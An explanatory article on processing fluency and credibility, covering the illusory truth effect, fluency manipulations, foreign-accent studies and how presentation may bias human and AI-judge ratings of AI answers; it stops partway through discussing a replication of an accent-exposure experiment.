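# Processing fluency and the credibility of human experts and AI answers

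## What processing fluency is and how it can distort a rating

Processing fluency is the ease a person feels in seeing, hearing or understanding something. Its opposite, disfluency, is the feeling of difficulty. Psychologists studying memory began systematic research on fluency in the 1980s. Psychologists have since found that the feeling affects judgments about unrelated matters, including whether a statement is true, whether a stranger deserves trust and whether a food additive is dangerous. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the subject more pressing. Readers often treat easy prose as a sign of truth, and according to *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), generative AI has brought the cost of producing such prose close to zero.

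Suppose a physicist tells a radio interviewer that her group has found a new superconductor. One listener hears her speaking from a studio. Another hears the same words over a poor telephone line, which makes her voice thin and tinny but leaves every word audible. From the poor sound, the second listener can infer something about the telephone connection, but nothing about the superconductor and almost nothing about the physicist. He might think that a careful scientist would have found a better telephone, but that is weak evidence at best.

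Listeners seem to let sound quality affect how they judge a speaker. In *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz played people the same conference talks in either high or low audio quality. In another experiment, they did the same with interviews from the American radio programme Science Friday. People thought less of both the research and the researcher when the sound was bad. The psychologist Brian Scholl noticed something similar at work. He recalled, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025), that the contributions of a colleague with a better microphone "just seemed somehow more profound". His laboratory then began to study the effect.

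### Where the feeling comes from

Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), in *Fluency shapes evaluations*, distinguish what a person processes from how easily they process it. A message has content, such as the claim about the superconductor. It also takes some effort to absorb, and that effort can produce a feeling.

Perceptual fluency is the ease of making out a stimulus. On the page, it depends on features such as the contrast between letters and background, the print font and the neatness of handwriting. In speech, the quality of the recording and the listener's familiarity with the speaker's accent matter. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping what the stimulus means, and it depends more on wording. Complex messages lower it, and Knight et al. (2025) mention rhyme and a good fit between meanings among the features that researchers use to change it. Repetition makes a statement easier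 to read and understand. People also tend to find repeated statements truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

A text may be hard to follow because the argument is incoherent, the light is poor or the reader is tired. According to Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, these causes produce much the same feeling, and the feeling doesn't clearly indicate its source, so the reader has to guess. In an experiment by Schwarz and Hyunjin Song, people read instructions for an exercise routine, and those who got a font that was hard to read expected the exercise itself to be harder. This mistake is an example of misattribution, which means taking a feeling that has one cause as evidence about something else.

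How people interpret the feeling of ease depends on the question they are trying to answer. When asked whether they have seen a picture before, they take ease as a sign of familiarity, even if the picture is only sharper than the others. When asked how long a picture stayed on the screen, they take the ease that comes from familiarity as a sign that it was shown for longer. Ratings typically rise with ease, but the direction depends partly on what people believe ease means. Winkielman and colleagues give the example of a reader who finds a text easy and may conclude that the author is a skilled writer, or a simpleton.

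Processing fluency is a state of the reader, but people who evaluate AI text use "fluency" for a property of the text. The rating instructions in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), for example, ask for a score from 0 to 5 for how smoothly and naturally an answer reads. A smooth text is usually easy to process, but not when it appears in pale grey type on a white page, and a specialist may easily read a clumsy abstract that everyone else finds hard to follow.

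### Delivery as a hidden variable

Suppose a teacher marks a handwritten essay and enters 62 in a register. The register has no column for the handwriting. But Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, report that highly legible handwriting brings more positive evaluations than less legible handwriting. Handwriting is then a hidden variable, that is, an influence on a rating that nobody records. A simple equation shows where it sits:

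rating = judged content + effect of delivery + noise

Judged content is the rater's assessment of the claim or essay, which may be mistaken. The effect of delivery is how much the handwriting, microphone or phrasing raises or lowers the rating beyond the judged content. Noise is everything that raises ratings about as often as it lowers them, such as a slip of the finger or a passing distraction.

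The last two terms behave differently when many people give ratings, because averaging reduces the noise but not the effect of delivery. Suppose listeners judge the physicist's claim to be worth 7 points out of 10, the poor line lowers her rating by 1 point, and noise moves each rating by a point or two in either direction. A researcher can learn very little from a single rating of 6. The average of a thousand ratings will be very close to 6, which is still a point too low.

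In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same logic to ratings of AI answers. They hypothesize that a rater's state of mind, such as strain after hours of distressing material, can bias ratings, though this still needs testing. The same statistics apply to how an answer is delivered. As the data grow, influences that are independent of one another and centred on a stable judgment average out, but influences that consistently push ratings in one direction remain, even if the raters never meet.

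An experimenter can isolate the effect of delivery by holding the content fixed. She plays one recording to two groups, clean to one and degraded to the other, and subtracts the average ratings:

average rating (clean) − average rating (degraded) = effect of clean delivery − effect of degraded delivery + leftover noise

The subtraction cancels out the judged content as long as both groups caught the same words. If the listeners on the bad line missed a sentence, they judged different content, and the subtraction no longer isolates the effect of delivery. The equation also simplifies by treating delivery as a fixed addition, since a bad line might well hurt a weak argument more than a strong one.

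### Felt ease, group stereotypes and better understanding

Delivery can affect a rating in three ways, but only the effect of felt ease is a fluency effect. It occurs when a listener finds speech hard to process and takes that effort as a sign about the claim or the person making it. Scholl's group, in *Are effects of perceptual (dis)fluency on social judgments specific to visual processing?*, call such effects "often normatively inappropriate", because how a message is presented, such as its font, has no necessary bearing on whether it is true. Telling people where the difficulty comes from may not remove the bias, although it should help if they are misattributing the difficulty. Brown, McLennan and colleagues, in *Dialing in to Digital Disruption*, gave people such instructions before they listened to recordings in a simulated court, and the bias against poor audio remained.

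Group stereotypes can affect a rating even when speech is easy to process. A voice or style may identify the speaker as a member of some group, and the listener then applies their own beliefs about that group. A listener may understand a foreign accent perfectly and still rate the speaker lower for being foreign. The cause is the stereotype rather than fluency, so making the sound clearer would not remove the effect.

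Clear delivery can also change a rating by improving the listener's understanding, which is not a distortion. She may catch more of the words, follow the argument and notice a qualification that she would otherwise have missed. Any resulting change in her rating comes from knowing more about the claim, so in the equation it belongs to judged content. Better understanding can also lower the rating, since the flaws in a bad argument are easier to notice when the speaker states it plainly.

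The physicist's microphone and birthplace have no bearing on superconductors, so a rating that changes with either is wrong. However, Schwarz points out that material is easier to process when it is coherent and fits what a person already knows, so ease can stand in for a more laborious check of the argument. People go wrong when they treat ease that comes from the font or the telephone line as though it came from the argument.

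Researchers on second-language speech distinguish intelligibility, which is how much a listener understands, from comprehensibility, which is how easy the understanding feels. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, listeners rated speakers as less warm and less competent on trials where they understood less or felt they had to work harder. A low rating alone therefore doesn't show whether the listener understood less or only found the speech harder to follow.

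Attitudes can also change how easy speech feels to understand. In *Comprehension under threat*, Shum, Tse and Wright (2026) describe earlier research in which instructors who thought poorly of international students' language skills rated nonnative speech as less comprehensible than their colleagues did, although they transcribed it about as accurately. In Shum and colleagues' own study, 691 native Cantonese speakers at university in Hong Kong rated recordings of people reading a short passage. Among the students who heard Cantonese, those who felt more threatened by Mainland Chinese people found speakers with a Putonghua (Mandarin) accent harder to understand, and greater difficulty was associated with lower ratings of the speakers. The study measured the sense of threat rather than manipulating it, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Even so, the findings are a reason not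 to treat a listener's report of difficulty as a plain measurement of the sound, since a stereotype may lower ratings partly by making the speech feel harder to understand.

Listeners' beliefs about accents can also affect how much processing difficulty influences their ratings. In *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, listeners judged how employable a speaker was. Those who believed more strongly that an accent reveals a person's other qualities, and that speakers can get rid of an accent if they choose, relied more on how hard the speech felt to process.

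### How people and machines rate AI answers

People often rate AI answers by reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Arena, a public website, uses such votes to rank language models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that people cast while the models are anonymous count toward the official rankings, and the site reveals the names straight after the vote. Records of choices like these, whether from volunteers or paid raters, are called preference data. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, perhaps because it is clearer or safer, and that every answer in the comparison may be wrong.

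A reward model is trained on preference data to predict which answer people would choose. It gives each answer to a question a single score, and developers then train another model to write answers that score highly. An AI judge is a language model that compares two answers in place of a person. Developers give it the question, the answers and written instructions, and use its verdicts to grade models or create more preference data. One influential set of instructions, which Lambert reprints, includes a request to ignore the length and order of the answers.

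Arena's rankings and the usual kind of reward model both rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. In the version for answers, each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so if delivery helps both answers equally, its effect cancels. But if A and B are equally good in content and A gains half a point from its delivery, the formula gives A about 62 percent of the votes. In the record, those votes look the same as votes for better content.

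Fluency may affect ratings more when raters compare answers side by side. Schwarz notes that fluency has a stronger influence when it changes from one item to the next than when each person sees only easy or only difficult material. A rater who reads a smooth answer right after a clumsy one experiences such a change. This evidence comes from laboratory tasks, though, and raters of AI answers may behave differently.

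How well such votes measure quality depends on the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that comparisons probably work as intended when one answer is clearly better. They are concerned about vaguer or more value-laden judgments, where choices may depend on surface wording or the order of presentation. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This shows that errors in such data need not cancel out, though the figure reflects inconsistency in general and does not estimate the effect of fluency. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for influences on raters that do not appear in the data. The paper includes a proof that ordinary preference learning merges these influences into one ranking by the Borda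 count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats on each ballot.

### Two questions about AI

The effect may also reach experts who disagree about the risks of AI. Their audience can seldom check the claims for itself, and some experts have better microphones or more familiar accents than others. How easy the speech feels to process, stereotypes and real differences in understanding could all affect the experts' credibility at once. The audience may also already know a good deal about the speakers, such as their posts and records, which could make the sound of a voice matter less.

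Presentation also seems to affect ratings of AI answers. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and tended to treat a large number of references as a sign of quality whether or not the references were credible. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies the psychology of fluency to recommend separating the effect of smooth language from factual correctness whenever people rate machine-written text. But processing fluency does not easily explain a preference for long answers, which usually take more work to read. Some stylistic features may also really help the reader, and Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information itself. A style bias, meaning a preference for length, formatting or tone that the content does not justify, is therefore not yet evidence of a fluency effect. To show one,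 a study would have to measure how easy the answers felt to read, as well as which ones raters preferred.

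## How ease of processing raises perceived truth

Most of the evidence that ease raises perceived truth comes from experiments on repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino ran one of the first in 1977. They asked people to judge the validity of a list of statements, then brought them back two and four weeks later to judge further lists, which mixed old statements with new ones. People rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not they were true. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of repeated opinions, one of the false statements was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies".

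### The standard experiment

The design has changed little since then. In the exposure phase, participants read or hear a set of statements, usually trivia that few people would know, such as "Starfish have no brains". They often rate how interesting each one is, which keeps them reading without prompting them to think about truth. In the test phase, which may come a few minutes or several weeks later, participants judge the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. The illusory truth effect is the difference between their average judgments of the old statements and the new ones.

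Researchers typically choose at random which statements each participant sees in the exposure phase, so a statement that is old for one person is new for another. This keeps the content the same when they compare old and new statements, as with the clean and degraded recordings of the physicist.

In a recent experiment by Schmidt and Heck (2026), reported in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, participants rated their interest in 36 trivia statements, worked on a puzzle, and then judged 72 statements as true or false. One group knew that only 30 percent of the 72 were true. This group judged 32 percent of the new obscure false statements to be true, and 42 percent of those they had seen before.

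### How large the effect is

In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of how repetition affects perceived truth, pooling the results of 51 studies. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.50 standard deviations when they compared repeated statements with new ones, and by 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. Twenty-three of the studies did not report standard deviations, so Dechêne and colleagues filled them in from the other studies. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, set out to update the meta-analysis but decided that the literature as a whole could not support a valid one, so they catalogued the studies instead.

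Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, went ahead with one. They pooled 366 estimates from 182 studies with 31,184 participants, and arrived at a corrected effect of g = 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Apart from a small adjustment for sample size, g is

g = (average for repeated statements − average for new statements) / standard deviation

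If the ratings of repeated and new statements form two bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap by 2Φ(−g/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For an effect size of g = 0.37, the overlap is about 85 percent. A random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of a new one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect. On a six-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, repetition would add a little over a third of a point. This effect is small and would matter most for statements about which people are nearly undecided.

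The correction adjusts for publication bias. Small studies give noisy results, and if researchers tend to publish the large, positive ones, the average of the published studies is too high. Ye and colleagues found signs of this in their data, so they estimated how the effect grows as studies become less precise, and used that to work out the effect a perfectly precise study would show. The *Supplementary Information* by Ye, Attali and colleagues gives an estimate of 0.57 without this correction.

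Ye and colleagues added the correction because a reviewer asked for it. In the *Peer Review File* published with the *Nature Communications* article, the statistical reviewer objected that the first draft noted the problem but did not adjust for it, so its estimates were probably inflated. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment becomes less accurate when studies differ widely. They also had to fill in many missing figures, including 136 standard deviations, but using other plausible values moved the result only between 0.35 and 0.44.

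The size of the effect varies widely across studies. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45 around the average of 0.37. Some designs should therefore produce an effect close to 1, and others no effect or a reversed one. The table gives Ye and colleagues' corrected estimates for the design features that made the clearest difference.

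| Feature of the experiment | Corrected g | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| First task: only reading or listening | 0.47 | 73 |
| First task: unrelated, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| First task: judging truth | 0.10 | 78 |
| No sign of whether the statement is true | 0.43 | 287 |
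| A sign that it is true | 0.70 | 33 |
| A sign that it is false | −0.18 | 40 |

These are simple group averages, so a difference between two rows may partly reflect other differences between the studies. In the last row, where participants learned during the exposure phase that a statement was false, repetition on average made it less believable than a new one. The kind of signal that a statement is false seems to matter, though there are few studies of each kind. Feedback after the exposure phase reversed the usual effect of repetition (−0.90, from seven estimates), while "false" labels left much of it in place (0.27, from five).

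Spoken and written statements produced about the same effect, and paraphrases produced at least as large an effect as exact repetitions. General warnings that some statements might be false did not reliably reduce the effect.

Nearly all the estimates come from experiments in which each person judged both old and new statements. Only five come from experiments in which separate groups saw all-old or all-new lists, and those average 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026), earlier work by Dechêne and colleagues showed that the effect occurs reliably only when people see easy and difficult statements together. If so, 0.37 describes how much a repeated claim gains over new claims shown beside it, and it may overstate the effect when everything a person reads is equally familiar.

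Another reviewer complained that the study's comparisons were not chosen to test theories and that it had not examined how the features combine. The published article concedes much of this. Its data show that repetition raises perceived truth, but they cannot show why.

### Colour, rhyme and fonts

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, but it also creates a memory of it, so a person may believe the statement because they recall having read it somewhere. To test ease by itself, researchers have to make a statement easier to process without showing it beforehand.

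Reber and Schwarz used colour to vary how easy statements were to read in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged a statement true more often when its colour stood out. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, they accepted the hard-to-read statements at about the rate expected by chance and the easy ones more often than that, whether or not the statements were true.

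This result is important because a blue sentence contains no more information than a yellow one, and the students had seen neither before. However, it has not held up well. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, in which a surprising change in contrast affected how true a statement seemed. Their participants read high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier, but neither contrast nor a surprising change in it affected how true the statements seemed. After pooling their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

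One of the reviewers of Ye and colleagues warned against inferring that ease of seeing matters less for perceived truth than ease of understanding. A change of colour may simply produce a weaker feeling of ease than repetition does, so nobody can compare the two kinds of ease fairly without first matching how easy each makes the statement feel. Until someone does, it is safer to conclude only that repetition has a dependable effect on perceived truth and that colour contrast may not.

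Rhyme is a third way to make a sentence easier to process. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) gave people unfamiliar sayings, in their original rhyming form ("Woes unite foes") or with a word changed to remove the rhyme ("Woes unite enemies"). People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the researchers told them to separate a saying's poetic quality from its meaning, as the misattribution account predicts. But rhyme is a less clean test than colour, because a rhyming line is also prettier and sounds like a proverb, which people may reasonably take as a sign that earlier generations found it useful. Far fewer experiments have tested rhyme than repetition, so the typical size of its effect is much less certain.

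Findings about fonts need similar caution. A well-known experiment suggested that people solve trick mathematics problems better when they are printed in a hard-to-read font, supposedly because the difficulty makes people think harder. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled its data with data from 16 replication attempts and found no effect on the number of correct answers. This result concerns problem solving, so it does not refute an effect of fonts on perceived truth, but it shows that a single striking font study, including Song and Schwarz's experiment with the exercise instructions, is weak evidence.

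### Two explanations of the effect

The leading explanation is misattribution. Suppose a woman reads on Monday that starfish have no brains, and on Thursday she sees the sentence again in a quiz. She processes it faster because she has read it before, so it feels easy. She takes that ease as a sign of truth instead of tracing it to Monday's reading. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes much the same sequence.

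The account allows the link between ease and truth to change, and Unkelbach (2007) tested this. He had people judge simple statements and told them whether they were right. For some participants, he arranged the colours so that the true statements were hard to read and the false ones easy. Ye and colleagues note that the illusory truth effect can reverse once people have learned to associate ease with falsehood. This reversal is hard to explain if repetition simply makes people more credulous. It also suggests that people adapt how much they rely on ease to their surroundings, which fits a finding in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that repetition has a smaller effect when most statements are false.

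The evidence on delay is less helpful. According to *The Trajectory of Truth*, the feeling of ease should fade with time, so the effect should shrink over longer delays. But people who notice that they have just read a statement may attribute the ease to that reading and discount it, which would make the effect smaller right after exposure. The account is therefore compatible with a fall, a rise, or a rise followed by a fall. Ye and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after that. These estimates show no sign of a weaker effect immediately after exposure, although the studies differ in many ways besides the delay.

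According to referential theory, the rival explanation, truth judgments depend on how many matching references a person has in memory and how coherently they fit together. "Starfish have no brains" refers to starfish, to brains and to a relation between them. On Monday the woman's memory links these ideas, if only weakly. On Thursday the sentence matches those links, so she judges it true. The sentence may also be easier to process by then, but according to the theory, ease alone is not enough to make it seem true.

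The two theories make different predictions when a statement shares its terms with an earlier one but contradicts it. "Starfish have brains" should be somewhat easier to read on Thursday after Monday's sentence, because the words are familiar, but it conflicts with the stored link. Ye and colleagues cite work by Udry and Barber, who argue that repeated terms do not raise perceived truth when the statements link them inconsistently. That supports referential theory. A defender of misattribution could reply that a contradiction feels difficult to process, so overall ease may not have risen.

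Colour contrast offers another way to tell the two theories apart. Easy-to-read blue letters add no matching content to memory, so if they make a new statement seem truer, ease must be enough on its own. Aktepe and Heck found no effect of colour, which weakens one of the best arguments that ease alone can raise belief. Misattribution could still explain the effect of repetition, where the feeling of ease may be stronger. Misattribution and matching content in memory could also both contribute to that effect.

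A third possibility is that people believe whatever they read unless they make the effort to reject it. *Illusory implications* (2025) traces this idea to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and contrasts it with explanations based on ease of processing. Default belief would explain why a single exposure is enough to raise perceived truth, but it explains less easily the reversal that Unkelbach produced.

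### Whether knowledge protects

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even when people could check it against what they know. Fazio and colleagues reported this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), challenging psychologists' long-held assumption that repetition works only on statements people cannot check. According to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which reanalyses one of their experiments, participants judged 176 statements. General-knowledge surveys suggested that they would know about half of the topics, such as which ocean is the largest, but not the other half, such as Billy the Kid's surname. Repetition raised perceived truth for both. A later study, *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, tested people's knowledge before the repetition instead of afterwards, and again knowledge gave no protection.

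Fazio and colleagues went further and asked which comes first. In a knowledge-first model, people search their memory and use ease only if they find nothing. In an ease-first model, they sometimes answer "true" because a statement feels easy, and search their memory only when they do not. Let K be the chance that a search finds the relevant knowledge, F the chance of relying on ease and G the chance of guessing "true". The chance of accepting a false statement is then

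knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose people have a 90 percent chance of knowing that a statement is false (K = 0.9), and repetition raises the chance that they judge it by ease (F) from 0 to 20 percent. When they use neither knowledge nor ease, they guess "true" half the time. In the knowledge-first model, repetition raises acceptance from 5 to 6 percent. In the ease-first model, it raises acceptance from 5 to 24 percent, because ease can keep people from consulting what they know. The data from 2015 fitted the ease-first model better.

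Shechter and Klauer, in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), and Schmidt and Heck, in another recent paper, question that comparison because Fazio and colleagues assumed people retrieve knowledge equally well for true and false statements. A true statement resembles the fact stored in memory, which makes the fact easier to retrieve. With a false statement, the person has to recall a different fact and notice that the two conflict. When Schmidt and Heck let K differ between true and false statements in the 2015 data, they estimated it at 0.68 for supposedly known truths and only 0.26 for supposedly known falsehoods, and the knowledge-first model then fitted well. Many participants may therefore not have retrieved the knowledge that was meant to protect them.

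Shechter and Klauer found that the two revised models did about equally well on seven existing data sets, so they designed new experiments to tell them apart. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. The effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the obvious ones. The knowledge-first model, unlike the ease-first model, fitted this pattern.

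Their second experiment is less convincing. Before each statement, 126 people in Freiburg saw either a useful hint or an irrelevant one. For a statement about which aircraft has no engine, the useful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Useful hints made people much more accurate. If knowledge came first, one would expect them to reduce the effect of repetition too, but they did not. The knowledge-first model still fitted better than its rival, but it did not fit well. Repetition also had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, which neither model predicts.

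Schmidt and Heck's results, by contrast, lean toward the ease-first model. In three experiments with 170, 208 and 240 participants, they varied the share of true statements and told people what it was. The ease-first model fitted all three, and in the third it did better than every version of the knowledge-first model, although their preregistered test did not reject the revised knowledge-first model. In the last two experiments, F was much higher among people who expected most statements to be true, but there is no obvious reason why that expectation should make them rely more on ease. This casts doubt on what either model measures. F may include recognition or other effects of repetition, so a good fit for the ease-first model is not direct evidence about ease.

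The dispute over which comes first is therefore open, but in the data from both sides, knowledge did not abolish the effect of repetition, even for obvious falsehoods. Repetition also raised belief in climate-sceptical claims among people who endorse climate science. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh give the example of the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal, which becomes more believable when repeated. However, people can still reject most of the falsehoods that repetition makes more believable. In Schmidt and Heck's first experiment, repetition raised acceptance of well-known falsehoods from 15 to 25 percent among people who expected 30 percent of the statements to be true.

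## Whether a foreign accent makes a speaker less believed

Foreign accents seem to be an everyday source of disfluency that lowers belief. Accented speech takes more effort to process than native speech, even when the listener understands every word, and millions of people work in a language they learned later in life. If effort alone makes a statement seem false, all of them lose some credibility for a reason unrelated to what they know.

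### What the two accounts predict

According to the ease account, listeners find accented speech hard to process and mistake the difficulty for a sign that the statement is false. If so, belief should fall as the speech gets harder to follow, and a native speaker who is equally hard to follow should lose just as much credibility. Belief should recover once listeners get used to the accent or realise that it is causing the difficulty.

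According to the stereotype account, the accent marks the speaker as a foreigner, and listeners apply their beliefs about foreigners or about a particular nation. The effect should then depend on the group and persist even when the speech is easy to follow. An accent could also make a speaker more believed, if listeners think well of the group. If listeners know that a speaker is only reading someone else's words, their opinion of what the speaker knows should no longer matter.

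Some findings do not show whether listeners doubt accented speakers because their speech is hard to understand or because of stereotypes. Shum and colleagues point out that ratings of speakers usually fall as accents get stronger, which they consider hard to explain by stereotypes alone. But a stronger accent may also make a speaker seem more foreign, and so strengthen the stereotype. A stereotype can also make speech feel harder to understand, so a correlation between felt difficulty and disbelief does not show which explanation is right. To separate them, experimenters have to change the difficulty while holding the stereotype fixed, or the reverse.

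### The original experiments

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, tried to remove the influence of stereotypes by presenting the speakers as mere messengers. Each of the 30 participants, all native speakers of American English, first recorded themselves reading five trivia statements aloud, and only afterwards learned from the experimenter which were true. They then listened to speakers they believed were earlier participants doing the same task, so they had good reason to think the speakers' own knowledge was irrelevant.

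The recordings came from three native speakers, three people with a mild accent and three with a heavy one. Each participant heard 45 statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can", 15 from each group of speakers. Participants rated each statement by marking a 14-centimetre line running from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The average mark was 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones.

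Both accented groups differed significantly from the native speakers, but the gaps were only about 5 percent of the line. Heavy accents reduced belief no more than mild ones, which is hard to explain if belief depends on how easy speech is to process. Lev-Ari and Keysar suggested that listeners may notice a heavy accent and try to correct for it, but not enough.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told 27 new participants that the study was about whether difficulty in understanding speakers affects belief in what they say. Participants heard five statements in a row from each speaker and then rated how hard that speaker was to understand. Mildly accented statements now averaged 7.52 and native ones 7.47, so the penalty for a mild accent disappeared. Heavily accented statements still averaged only 6.90. Across speakers, participants believed statements less when they rated the speaker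 harder to understand.

We would expect this if people misattribute difficulty and can only partly correct for it. However, participants who have just learned the hypothesis may raise their ratings of foreign speakers simply to appear fair, whether difficulty or prejudice had lowered them. Lev-Ari and Keysar also caution that the two experiments' procedures differed too much for a direct comparison. With so few participants, a gap of 0.64 cm could easily have disappeared by chance.

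The messenger design rules out one version of the stereotype account, in which listeners assume that foreigners know less, but not a vaguer reaction, such as a slight dislike of foreign voices that makes the statements seem less believable. Lev-Ari and Keysar reply that participants could not identify the speakers' native languages afterwards, but a listener can hear that someone is foreign without knowing where they are from. The study also used only three voices for each kind of accent. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between listeners and between statements, but not between speakers, so a few unappealing voices could have produced much of the gap.

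### Experiments that found no effect

In *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, Souza and Markman (2013) first tried to extend the finding to background noise, but noise made statements harder to understand, not less believable. They then had 65 students in Texas judge 48 trivia statements recorded by native speakers of English, Brazilian Portuguese and Korean. The students believed all three groups about equally, even though other listeners had rated the foreign speakers as clearly accented.

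An accent can be obvious without being hard to follow, and Souza and Markman had not measured difficulty in that experiment. In their next one, which used spoken product reviews, a separate group of listeners rated difficulty on a seven-point scale, giving the accented reviews an average of 3.54 and the native ones 1.05. Sixty other students read a product's specifications, heard a favourable or unfavourable review, and estimated the price. If people discount what they find hard to process, an accented review should move the estimate less in either direction. The students gave much higher estimates after favourable reviews than after unfavourable ones, and the accent made no reliable difference to that gap.

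The price experiment is stronger evidence against the ease account than most of the other null results, because Souza and Markman showed that the accented speech was harder to process. But the test is indirect, since a student can doubt a reviewer and still let the review change their guess about what a camera costs.

Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, describe another replication attempt, which Stocker made in Switzerland in 2017 with French, Swiss-German, Italian and English accents. Stocker tested 377 listeners, far more than the original study, and found no effect of a foreign accent on belief. The listeners did hold different stereotypes about how credible the language communities were, but evidently didn't apply them to the sentences they heard, which is also a problem for the stereotype account.

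Lorenzoni and colleagues suspected that hearing native and foreign voices in turn draws attention to who belongs to which group, so they had some of their 60 Italian listeners hear only native speakers of Italian and the rest hear only foreigners. They also used 40 speakers, 20 of them foreigners from 16 countries. This made the result less dependent on any one voice and gave listeners little chance to adapt to a particular accent.

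One study used the standard procedure for the illusory truth effect, with 40 repeated statements, 40 new ones and a six-point scale. New statements averaged 3.58 from native speakers and 3.50 from foreign speakers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Repeated statements averaged 4.17 and 4.15. Repetition raised belief by more than half a point for both groups of speakers, while accent had almost no effect.

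Lorenzoni and colleagues take this as evidence against the ease account, but splitting the listeners into groups may have weakened any effect of ease as well as the stereotypes. Ease matters most by contrast, and those who heard only foreign speakers had no easy native speech to compare them with. At the end of the experiment, they also rated the foreign speakers nearly as intelligible as the other group rated the native ones, at 5.07 against 5.30 out of 6. If the foreign speech was only slightly harder for them to understand, the ease account predicts only a slight loss of belief.

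Not all published results are negative. Lorenzoni and colleagues also cite two studies that partly confirmed the original pattern, and one of the original researchers found the strongest apparent support in a new experiment with Polish accents.

### An exposure experiment and its replication

Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021), in *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers*, tried to make an accent easier to understand without changing who the speakers were. Their 220 participants, all native speakers of British English, first listened to eight short stories, some hearing British speakers and others Polish-accented ones. Everyone then judged 50 trivia statements, half in each accent, on a 100-point scale. Finally, they transcribed eight sentences recorded by the Polish-accented speakers.

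Three years later, *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same recordings. The researchers preregistered their plan, recruited 222 people in England through the paid research site Prolific, and analysed 216 people's answers. They also recalculated the averages from the original data. The last column of the table gives the number of words, out of 60, that listeners transcribed correctly from the Polish-accented sentences.

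| Study and accent of the stories | Belief in British-accented statements | Belief in Polish-accented statements | Words transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, British stories | 60.48 | 38.23 | 35.99 |
| Original, Polish-accented stories | 57.96 | 43.77 | 51.71 |
| Replication, British stories | 53 to 55 | 53 to 55 | 50.47 |
| Replication, Polish-accented stories | 53 to 55 | 53 to 55 | 50.10 |

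In the original data, people who had heard only British-accented stories believed the British-accented statements 22 points more than the Polish-accented ones. Among people who had heard Polish-accented stories, the gap was 14 points. This second group also transcribed the Polish-accented sentences much better, and Grabka and Lev-Ari estimated that this improvement accounted for 90 percent of the effect of exposure on belief. The researchers concluded that difficulty processing the accent causes the bias and that a few minutes of listening can reduce it.

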